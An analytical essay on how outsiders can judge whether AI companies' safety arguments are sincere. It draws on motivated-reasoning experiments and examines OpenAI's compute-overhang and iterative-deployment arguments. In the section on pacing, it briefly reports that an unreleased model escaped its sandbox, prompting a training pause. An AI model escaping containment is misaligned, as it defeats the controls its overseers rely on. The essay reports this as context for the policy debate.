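# Judging whether AI companies' safety arguments for releasing and scaling models are sincere

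## What it means for a safety argument to be sincere, and how to test it

Companies that develop frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, often defend their plans on grounds of safety. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that building powerful AI sooner is safer than building it later. Such arguments tend to recommend what the company would want to do anyway, since releasing a model brings in customers and training the next one keeps investors. When an executive publicly claims that releasing a model is the safer course, regulators, journalists and prospective employees have to ask whether the claim is true and whether the executive believes it because of the evidence or because it justifies the release.

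Whether a safety argument is true is a separate question from whether it benefits the company making it. An airline makes money when people believe that flying is safer than driving, and the claim is true. An AI company may likewise be right about a release and profit from being right. If an argument is convenient for the company, that is only a reason for outsiders to examine it more closely.

### Cynicism, motivated reasoning and selection

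The executive may be making a cynical claim, saying something they don't believe because lawmakers and recruits respond well to it. Or they may be using motivated reasoning, having reached the belief because it is convenient while sincerely thinking it follows from the evidence. Or they may hold the view on the merits. In that case they believe it because of the evidence, and would give it up if the evidence changed but not just because it became inconvenient.

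People who have persuaded themselves of a safety argument because it suits their interests still believe it, so we would ordinarily call them sincere, and they would pass a perfect lie detector test. Asking whether people at an AI company really believe their argument therefore only identifies the cynics. A more useful question is whether they would still believe it if they stood to profit from the opposite conclusion.

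People do not always fit one category. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that what people declare in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. An engineer might accept an argument about catastrophe in the abstract and never feel any dread about it. Companies are even harder to categorize, because a company's "belief" is shorthand for the views of whoever makes its decisions, and some of those people may be cynics while others are not.

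Selection can produce a consensus that suits a company even when none of its staff are cynical or engaged in motivated reasoning. Suppose that half of 100 qualified researchers think a fast schedule is safe enough and half think it reckless. A company with a fast schedule offers all of them jobs. Forty of the confident ones and five of the worried ones accept, but the five resign within two years. The remaining 40 all agree with the schedule, and each may have reached that view honestly, before any salary depended on it. An outsider can't infer anything from their agreement about opinion in the field, which is still evenly split.

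*Making Sense of the Death Race* claims that the people who truly understood the danger of superintelligence did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine. The claim draws on conversations with many of the founders before they started their companies, but the paper gives no data for it. The argument also risks being circular. The paper quotes Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If founding a company proves that someone did not take the danger seriously, then no founder, including Altman, could be a counterexample. The weaker claim that founders and early staff were on average more optimistic than the people who stayed away is much easier to accept.

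### How people come to believe what suits them

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed many psychological experiments and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the memories, rules and strategies they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those most likely to yield it.

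In Kunda's account, however, people who favor a conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer," and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough evidence for it. The bias comes from how they search for that evidence. Students who want to believe that they will do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. They do not notice that their goal affected what they found, or that a different goal would have led them to different facts, perhaps enough to justify the opposite view. Kunda uses the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

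A careful, well-evidenced safety argument does not rule out motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner tries to construct exactly that kind of argument. Clear evidence leaves little room for motivated reasoning, but predictions about the social effects of a technology that nobody has yet built leave a great deal of room for it.

Researchers in Kunda's field argued for years over whether people draw flattering conclusions because they want them to be true. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might draw such conclusions simply because they fitted their existing beliefs. The same doubt applies to an AI executive who has spent a career expecting good things from AI. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which answer each participant has a reason to want.

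Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their collaborators based their best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had identical material. Before bargaining, both wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a guess within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees mounting every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

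Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. Others read the file and wrote down their estimates first, then learned their side just before bargaining began. Everyone bargained with the same facts and knew their role, so the order should have made no difference to people who were merely bargaining hard. The researchers expected it to matter because they thought it was easier to read evidence with a slant than to bend an honest estimate afterward. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did settle less often.

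*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in this series of experiments predicted awards almost twice as high as defendants did. The paper's own experiment, with 98 business students in 49 pairs, tested a way to narrow that gap. The researchers asked half the participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction. Among the pairs who did this, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $4,676 on average, and 4 percent failed to settle. Among the other pairs, the average gap was $21,783, and 35 percent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had changed neither their predictions nor their settlement rates.

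The effect may be smaller than the 1995 experiment suggested. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) reran that experiment in a computer laboratory and found an effect in the same direction but substantially smaller. Their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still judge the replication a success, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements they observed.

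*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) provides stronger evidence of bias in beliefs. In the study, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument on insider trading, with sides assigned at random. Afterward, over 50 percent of those who had represented the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20 percent of those who had represented the respondent. Students who had played the judge fell in between. The bias appeared even though most students had spent 40 minutes or less with their role. Reminding some of them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after the role ends, when students no longer have a motive for it, but notes that the mechanism hardly matters in practice.

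Such participants also believed their own biased assessments. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore et al., 2010) compared the judgments people gave publicly with those they gave privately, under clear incentives to be objective, and found them consistent.

These experiments used students with small stakes and lasted a single afternoon. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) adds field evidence from negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which suggests that stakes bias professionals too. Working lawyers also favor their own side when they predict outcomes, but Spamann notes that they choose whom to work for, so selection could explain it. AI researchers also choose their employers. The experiments show that a stake can quickly bias honest judgment, but not how much it has biased anyone's judgment at a particular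 company.

### Why motive matters when the argument is out of reach

A serious objection to judging sincerity at all is that rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a recognized error, the genetic fallacy. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows, it is sound whatever shares the arguer holds. A critic who responds to a safety argument by discussing the company's revenue hasn't addressed the argument.

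The objection holds for arguments that outsiders can check. When a company publishes its data and reasoning, people should examine those. But much of the case for releasing a model depends on tests of systems that outsiders have never used, on how safeguards perform in practice, and on what rivals are about to do. On these points the company offers testimony as well as argument, and the value of that testimony depends on whether the company would have said the same thing if it were false.

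Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions might still be correct, but you no longer have that reason to believe them. A strong motive has a similar effect. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it was, the announcement carries no information, and listeners should return to what they believed before they heard it. People who accuse companies of self-interest often go further and mistakenly conclude that the model is dangerous.

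Goldman asks more broadly how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Novices can rarely judge technical premises themselves, but they can sometimes tell who is doing better in a debate. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quickness and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. The same caution applies to companies with communications departments, which can make a weak argument sound polished.

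He is also wary of treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, and a rumor gains no credibility when people who merely heard it repeat it. Two hundred employees who endorse a company's safety case may each have judged it independently, or they may have deferred to the same three colleagues.

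Not every philosopher thinks this program can succeed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but argues for abandoning the problem as Goldman framed it. The difficulty is milder in one respect with AI companies, because many outsiders have the training to assess a safety case and lack only access to the models and records, which a company can choose to grant.

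### Weighing words and costly acts

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. "Safety is our highest priority" is an example, since careful and careless companies can both say it. Cheap talk can still be useful when it includes a specific promise, because outsiders can compare the promise with the company's later conduct, and breaking it may then harm the company.

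A costly signal is an act whose expense makes it much easier for a sincere party to justify than for an insincere one. Expense alone doesn't show sincerity. For example, a company might spend heavily to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That protects the public from thieves, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a company indifferent to safety would spend about as much.

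Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of its rival before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

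The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider considers three explanations of a company's safety position equally likely. For each one, the outsider estimates how likely the company would be to publish a safety policy if that explanation were true, and how likely it would be to refuse a lucrative contract on safety grounds.

| Explanation of the position | Before the evidence | Chance of publishing a policy | Chance of refusing the contract | After a refusal |
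|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held on the merits | 33% | 95% | 30% | 60% |
| Motivated reasoning | 33% | 90% | 18% | 36% |
| Cynical claim | 33% | 90% | 2% | 4% |

The prior odds that the company holds its position on the merits are 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. Publishing a policy raises this only to about 35 percent, because almost every company would publish one (the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06). The refusal has a 30 percent chance if the company holds its position on the merits, and an average chance of 10 percent under the two rival explanations. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises the prior odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent.

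The refusal mainly lowers the probability of cynicism, from 33 percent to 4. The probability of motivated reasoning rises slightly, because people who have sincerely talked themselves into a convenient view of their own company may make real sacrifices for it. Sacrifices are therefore much better evidence against lying than against self-deception. Not refusing is also evidence, though weaker. Its likelihood ratio is 70/90, which lowers the probability of the merits explanation from 33 percent to 28.

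Multiplying such ratios together is legitimate only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis. Suppose the company refuses a second contract. Counting another factor of 3 would raise the probability to 82 percent. But a company already praised for one refusal has a reputation to protect, and might well refuse again whatever its leaders believed. If the chance of a second refusal, given the first, is 90 percent on the merits and 75 percent otherwise, the new ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises to 64 percent. A refusal, the blog post announcing it and the admiring interviews that follow amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Damaging evidence can be correlated too, as when five news stories rely on one disgruntled source.

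### Four tests

Outsiders can come closest to the Babcock experiments, which varied people's stake in a case while keeping the case file the same, by asking whether a company's position changes when its stake in that position changes. This test is most informative when the company's financial incentives change but the evidence about safety doesn't. For example, if a large contract comes up for signature or a funding round opens, and within weeks the company revises a safety rule that had stood for years, that would be evidence against its sincerity. Keeping the rule under the same pressure would be evidence for it.

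Often, though, costs and evidence change together. When a rival releases a comparable model, holding back becomes more expensive and also does less good, because much of the danger already exists. Companies then appeal to marginal risk, the risk one company adds given what its rivals are already doing. A policy change at that moment could reflect either the merits of that argument or the company's convenience. A more serious problem is that leaders who think the world is safer with their company at the frontier will count lost revenue as lost safety, and can then give a safety reason for avoiding almost any cost. The test works best where the company wrote down in advance what would change its mind.

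Safety arguments also contain predictions, and outsiders can check whether those come true. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot assess its truth, and exoteric if a novice can, either now or later. An executive's claim about a training method may be esoteric, but two years later anyone may be able to check a forecast that follows from it. A prediction is a good test if it is specific, has a date, and would fail if the critics were right. Claims that a release was "safer than the alternative" rarely qualify, because nobody can observe the alternative.

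A failed prediction is better evidence of poor judgment than of insincerity, because honest people make wrong predictions too, and a cynic's may be correct. Spamann notes that when the truth is unknown, no single forecast can be called biased, but a systematic difference between the forecasts of people on opposite sides can. A company's record can be judged in a similar way. If its errors nearly always favor faster release, rather than falling on both sides of the truth, ordinary ignorance is a less likely explanation, although it takes a fair number of forecasts to establish such a pattern. The company's response to a failed prediction also matters, because people who held the argument on its merits should lose some confidence in it or explain why they have not.

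Insiders have seen the test results and sat in the meetings, so their dissent and departures provide information that outsiders can't get from reading policies. Leaving can make an insider's concerns more credible because of what they sacrifice, particularly if they give up unvested shares. Those who stay and criticize the company may sacrifice even more. Insiders' accounts are stronger evidence when several people independently give the same one and when documents support it.

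Staff departures and complaints can easily mislead as a test of sincerity. People leave large companies every month over pay, boredom or quarrels with a manager, and a former employee who has joined a rival has a competing interest. Silence is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect contentment, a confidentiality agreement or a wish to keep working in the industry. Once the doubters have left, an internal survey will show more agreement than before, even though nobody has changed their mind. Counting complaints can even rank companies backward, because a firm that tolerates open argument will have more visible complaints than one that punishes it.

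The remaining test is for safetywashing, which means presenting work or policies as safety when they mainly serve capability, sales or reputation. One way to check is to consider whether the company would have done the same work if nobody had credited it as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but customers also pay for it, so a company with no interest in safety would do it too. Projects that slow a product down, or that help competitors as much as the company that paid for them, are better evidence of sincerity.

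Safety work can be real even when it is commercially useful, and the test most often goes wrong by overlooking this. Good brakes, for example, help sell a car and also make it safer. A charge of safetywashing is about how a company describes its work and what the work mainly achieves, neither of which settles what its researchers believe. Research results don't settle whether a company is sincere either, because a cynical company may fund excellent research to improve its image, and a sincere one may spend heavily on methods that turn out not to work.

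In the bargaining experiments, writing down the weaknesses of one's own case reduced bias, but reminders to be neutral and warnings about bias did not. An executive who acknowledges in general terms that the company has commercial incentives is doing roughly what failed in the experiments. Publishing the strongest specific objections to the company's own release, with the evidence that would show they were right, is closer to what worked, which suggests looking for this under all four headings. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgments to others reason with less bias if they learn this before they see the information, but not if they learn it afterward. Outside review that a company agrees to before testing a model should therefore be worth more than review it arranges once the decision has taken shape.

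### The incentives of critics

People who accuse AI companies of holding convenient beliefs also benefit from what they themselves believe. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that warns of extinction from AI and depends on donors who take the warning seriously. If its staff concluded that the danger was slight, donors would have much less reason to give. Other critics are selling books, running for office, or competing with the companies they criticize. Selection affects critics' views too, because researchers who decide that the risks are small tend to leave organizations devoted to reducing them.

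A founder's shares may be worth billions, while a charity researcher earns a salary and could perhaps earn more at an AI company, so money alone is a less plausible explanation for the critics' views. But it is also hard to give up a prediction that your public reputation is built on, or that your friends share. The four tests therefore apply to critics too, including the question of whether their forecasts err mostly toward alarm. They also apply to the person running them. When Babcock and colleagues told disputants about self-serving bias, the disputants expected to find it in the other side and seemed to think themselves immune.

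## OpenAI's argument that building sooner is safer

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans." Altman warned of "drastic accidents" and wrote that the company would operate as if the risks were existential. He also suggested that AGI could be safer if it arrived early, although someone who believes the risks are that serious might be expected to want it later, or never.

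Sam Altman sorted possible futures into a two-by-two grid, by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us" think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, which is unused computing power that could make AI progress jump once someone exploits it. Readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argued about this passage in the thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

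### The premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because developers can learn from each system how to control the next and society has time to adapt.
2. Takeoff will be fast if the developers of the first AGI have plenty of spare computing power to scale it up, and slow if they have to wait for more chips.
3. Spare computing power builds up during a delay, because chips get cheaper and more plentiful even if nobody is building AGI.
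4. Time gained during takeoff is worth more than time given up before it.
5. So it is safer to build AGI sooner.

Altman's conclusion depends on accepting less time before AGI in exchange for more time during takeoff, though he did not spell out this trade. Hadshar and Lintz defend it explicitly in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which predates the dispute over Altman's chip plans. Altman does offer some support for it in his essay, where he remarks that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is generally true, researchers learn more from a year working with a nearly dangerous system than from a year waiting for one.

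Altman also wrote that short timelines "seem more amenable to coordination," without explaining why. Perhaps fewer companies would be at the frontier, and a handful can agree more easily than dozens. One LessWrong reader was open to this idea but thought that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies, which both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

### Two worlds

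An example with invented numbers shows how an overhang works. Suppose that the first human-level system needs 1 million chips and that a far more dangerous successor needs 32 million, with no other difference between them. Suppose also that developers can get 1 million chips today and that this number doubles every two years. It then reaches 32 million after five doublings, or ten years.

In one world, developers build the human-level system immediately, using every chip they can get. They know how to build the successor but have to wait ten years for the hardware. In the other world, everyone stops AI research for ten years while chipmakers keep working. When research resumes, the human-level system takes up only 1/32 of the available chips, and its developers can build the successor as soon as they decide to use the rest.

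| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| First human-level system | Year 0 | Year 10 |
| Chips available at that point | 1 million | 32 million |
| Dangerous successor possible | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Time to study the first system | 10 years | Almost none |

The dangerous successor becomes possible in year 10 either way, but starting early gives researchers ten years with a weaker system of the same kind. On these assumptions, Altman's argument is good.

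In the example, however, the late start is a deliberate halt. A LessWrong reader pointed out that "ten-year timelines" could also mean that research continues and AGI takes ten years to build. In that case developers use new chips as they appear, so an unused stock need not build up. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause followed by a rush than against steady, slower work.

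The argument also assumes that starting early doesn't change how fast the supply of chips grows. Suppose the first human-level system leads investors to pay for new factories, and the number of chips doubles every six months instead of every two years. Five doublings then take two and a half years instead of ten. Researchers get a quarter of the time to study the first system, and the dangerous successor arrives seven and a half years sooner than it would have in either world.

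### The plan to build more chips

In 2023, OpenAI was already doing what it argued for, so acting on the argument required no sacrifice. Altman promised restraint later, such as slowing down "at critical junctures." In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Altman's essay to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

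A year later, in February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The next day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. Lovely argued that making computing power cheaper speeds up AI without necessarily improving our understanding of it.

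This case is nearly ideal for the cost test, which checks whether people change their position when it becomes more or less convenient to hold. An executive who accepted the overhang argument on its merits would have had a reason to drop the chip plan, shrink it, or explain why the argument did not apply.

One reason for caution is that the newspaper described talks by Altman, not a deal, while the essay gave the view of "many of us" at OpenAI. Lovely notes that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the essay. Some of those who shaped it may have taken the overhang more seriously than Altman did. The sum was also implausible, and Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise it. But even 1 percent of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment, and a failed attempt to raise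 the money would still show what Altman was willing to do.

### The replies

In the debate that followed Lovely's article, some readers defended the plan by arguing that heavy early investment makes progress smoother. A participant who works on AI chips imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Hardware that once cost $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion, and someone would eventually use it to train an enormous system without any experience of smaller ones. If investors pay for the chips now, each batch goes straight into use, and developers discover problems as they scale up. The new chips would also suit today's AI networks and might be unable to run a very different and more dangerous kind of system.

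Critics answered that the argument should compare the existing industry with Altman's extra chips to the same industry without them, since nobody was proposing to ignore AI for twenty years. In that comparison, extra chips seem more likely to speed up takeoff. Keeping the chips busy doesn't help much, because a company using 32 million chips to serve customers can reassign them to training whenever it likes. Specialized hardware offers protection only if the dangerous system differs greatly from current ones, because the hardware would be ideal for a scaled-up version of them.

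Another defense of the chip plan was that chips may not be the main bottleneck in AI progress. Two thought experiments from the debate show that the effect of a delay or acceleration on takeoff depends on whether it relieves the main bottleneck. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster or slower. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AI might exist by morning. If the bottleneck is good ideas, data or electricity, more chips might do little harm. But accepting this defense means giving up Altman's 2023 argument, which relied on a shortage of chips to keep takeoff slow. And if the missing ingredient is a single good idea, more chips would make the jump bigger once somebody has it.

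The word "overhang" is also ambiguous. One LessWrong reader took Altman to mean hardware that piles up during a delay. Another used the word for the gap between the computing power developers currently use and the most they could use if they tried. Under the second definition, an early AGI might come with a very large overhang, since nobody would yet have scaled up to the limit, and Altman's conclusion would be backward. That definition also provides the best defense of the chip plan. If investors pay for training at nearly the largest scale anyone can afford, and AGI arrives as a result, little room would remain for a sudden expansion, but new factories would keep raising the limit afterward.

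Some of this reasoning was available before the chip plans. Altman's essay was ambiguous from the start, and the LessWrong reader who pointed out the ambiguity also asked whether the argument assumed that algorithms improve in jumps. Hadshar and Lintz had listed a sudden increase in the money available for computing as one way an overhang could appear, which implies that steady early spending might prevent one. The points about specialized chips and immediate feedback, and the attempt to find a bottleneck other than chips, came after the news report.

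These defenses, which came from readers, show that someone could favor both short timelines and more chips without contradiction, but not that Altman had reconciled the two this way before the talks began. Lovely ended by inviting Altman to explain any change of mind about overhangs.

### Data centers and "pacing"

OpenAI has since made deals for computing power on a scale that makes the 2024 report more plausible. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. During that year it secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, though that is their maximum value, not money already spent. These deals are stronger evidence than the chip talks because the company itself made them. The reply about smoothing also fits them better, since data centers use chips while factories add to the supply. But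 orders this large also give chipmakers a reason to build factories.

Meanwhile, the company's account of the danger changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a later OpenAI blog post that presented AGI as the result of steady improvement rather than one dramatic moment. If progress will be continuous anyway, OpenAI has less reason to hurry to avoid a sudden jump.

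By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were arguing for slower development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman reposted the essay and called it important. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

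In November, Pachocki (2026) went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed "common limits" on training. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

This is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument. If developers stop at a limit while data centers keep growing, a large stock of chips will be available when the limit lifts, much like the late start in the example. Hadshar and Lintz had cited a moratorium on large training runs as a case of this. Anyone who still accepted the 2023 argument would want to know what happens to the chips while the limit is in place.

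But the change is partly consistent with the 2023 essay, which expected AI developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments and suggested that the most advanced ones might agree to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. Altman could say that the early start has happened and that 2026 is the slow part. We therefore can't tell from support for pacing whether OpenAI's leaders still believe in the overhang, have rejected it, or have stopped thinking about it.

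How much OpenAI would lose under its new position is also hard to judge. Altman told staff that pacing would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at about the same time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI could therefore use chips freed from training to serve paying customers, which would offset some of the loss. Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's training measurements was a clearer sacrifice, because it showed competitors where the company stood.

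### Whether computing power drives progress

The overhang argument assumes that chips limit the speed of takeoff. In December 2026, Anthropic released information that weakens this premise. Responding to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This was far less computation than outsiders had assumed, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power.

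What matters for takeoff is therefore something like this product:

effective computing power = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each year researchers halve the number of chips the dangerous successor needs, while the number available still doubles every two years. Effective computing power then doubles one and a half times a year, and the early world reaches the successor after about three years and four months instead of ten. An early start now brings the date of the dangerous system forward by more than six years, rather than leaving it unchanged, assuming that a halt would have stopped work on algorithms as well as on models.

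However, Kaplan's figures do not make the chip build-out harmless. Because the two factors multiply, each improvement in algorithms increases what every existing chip can do. A data center that is fully used today could have an overhang next year without any new chips.

The disclosure covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cautions that the largest ones may have used more. More generally, the estimates of algorithmic progress collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

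Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarizes *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which uses experiments to attribute 91 percent of efficiency gains, extrapolated to large models, to two innovations. These are the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both improve efficiency much more at large scale, so developers with few chips would have gained little from them.

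Researchers need chips to find better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling computing power alone then raises the rate of progress by about 37 percent, and doubling labor alone by about 46 percent. Kaplan also still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On this evidence, chips play a large role in progress, but much of that role is indirect, and a chip shortage would slow progress less reliably than the 2023 argument required.

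Altman also predicted that short timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely. Progress has recently sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

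Neither result refutes the prediction. Faster improvement might still be gradual enough for people to adapt, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. The prediction error that Cotra and Denain studied is also an imperfect measure of ability. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical errors, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of capability. The gains came from a later stage of training that prediction error does not capture. Still, supporters who expected an early start to keep progress slow would have hoped for different trends.

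### Dropped, or never believed

OpenAI's conduct since 2023 is good evidence that the overhang argument did not restrain its pursuit of computing power, but much weaker evidence about what Altman and others believed when they published the essay. A motivated reasoner could have believed everything in the essay and still ignored its argument once it became inconvenient.

Several facts make it plausible that at least some people at OpenAI believed the argument. Hadshar and Lintz found it persuasive enough to develop at length. OpenAI's essay also included ideas that could hurt the company if anyone held it to them, such as independent audits before releases and limits on the growth of training. One LessWrong reader pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described delaying the model's release to reduce acceleration. However, that delay fits better with general caution than with a preference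 for short timelines.

The timing counts against a simple change of mind. Reports of Altman's chip plans in the Middle East began to appear after the board crisis of November 2023, about nine months after the essay. Anthropic's figures on algorithms came out three years after that, so they could not have prompted the plans. OpenAI may have had similar data of its own, and if its leaders concluded that chips were not the main bottleneck, they would have had an honest reason to drop the argument. But they would also have had a reason to tell the public, because the argument had been part of their case for building AGI quickly.

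Motivated reasoning fits this record better than cynicism, because nothing in it shows that Altman disbelieved the argument in February 2023. Private messages or drafts from the time could show that he did. Notes from the chip talks would help with the separate question of why the argument lost its influence, especially if they recorded whether anyone raised the overhang and what answer they got.

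## OpenAI's argument for releasing models step by step

Besides its overhang argument about when to build powerful AI, OpenAI has an older argument about when to release it. Under iterative deployment, the company releases successive models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one before a more powerful one arrives. OpenAI also makes money by releasing models, so outsiders again have reason to ask whether it holds the argument on its merits.

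### From GPT-2 to "deployment aids safety"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about "malicious applications," such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss such systems. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025).

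OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing a version with roughly 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by versions with 350 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to analyze risks and benefits. Outside partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* stated that OpenAI could change its plan to release the largest version in response to a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already public.

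OpenAI went ahead with its plan and released the largest GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell had found that people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

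By April 2023, four months after opening ChatGPT to the public, OpenAI was putting more weight on what it could learn from releases. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. But OpenAI had also held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it, and thought later systems might need longer.

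*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. If it will arrive in a sudden jump, developers can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." OpenAI said that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. If AGI will instead emerge through a series of gradually better systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." On this view, the longer a developer withholds a model, the bigger the change people face when it comes out, because they can't adapt to a model they have never used.

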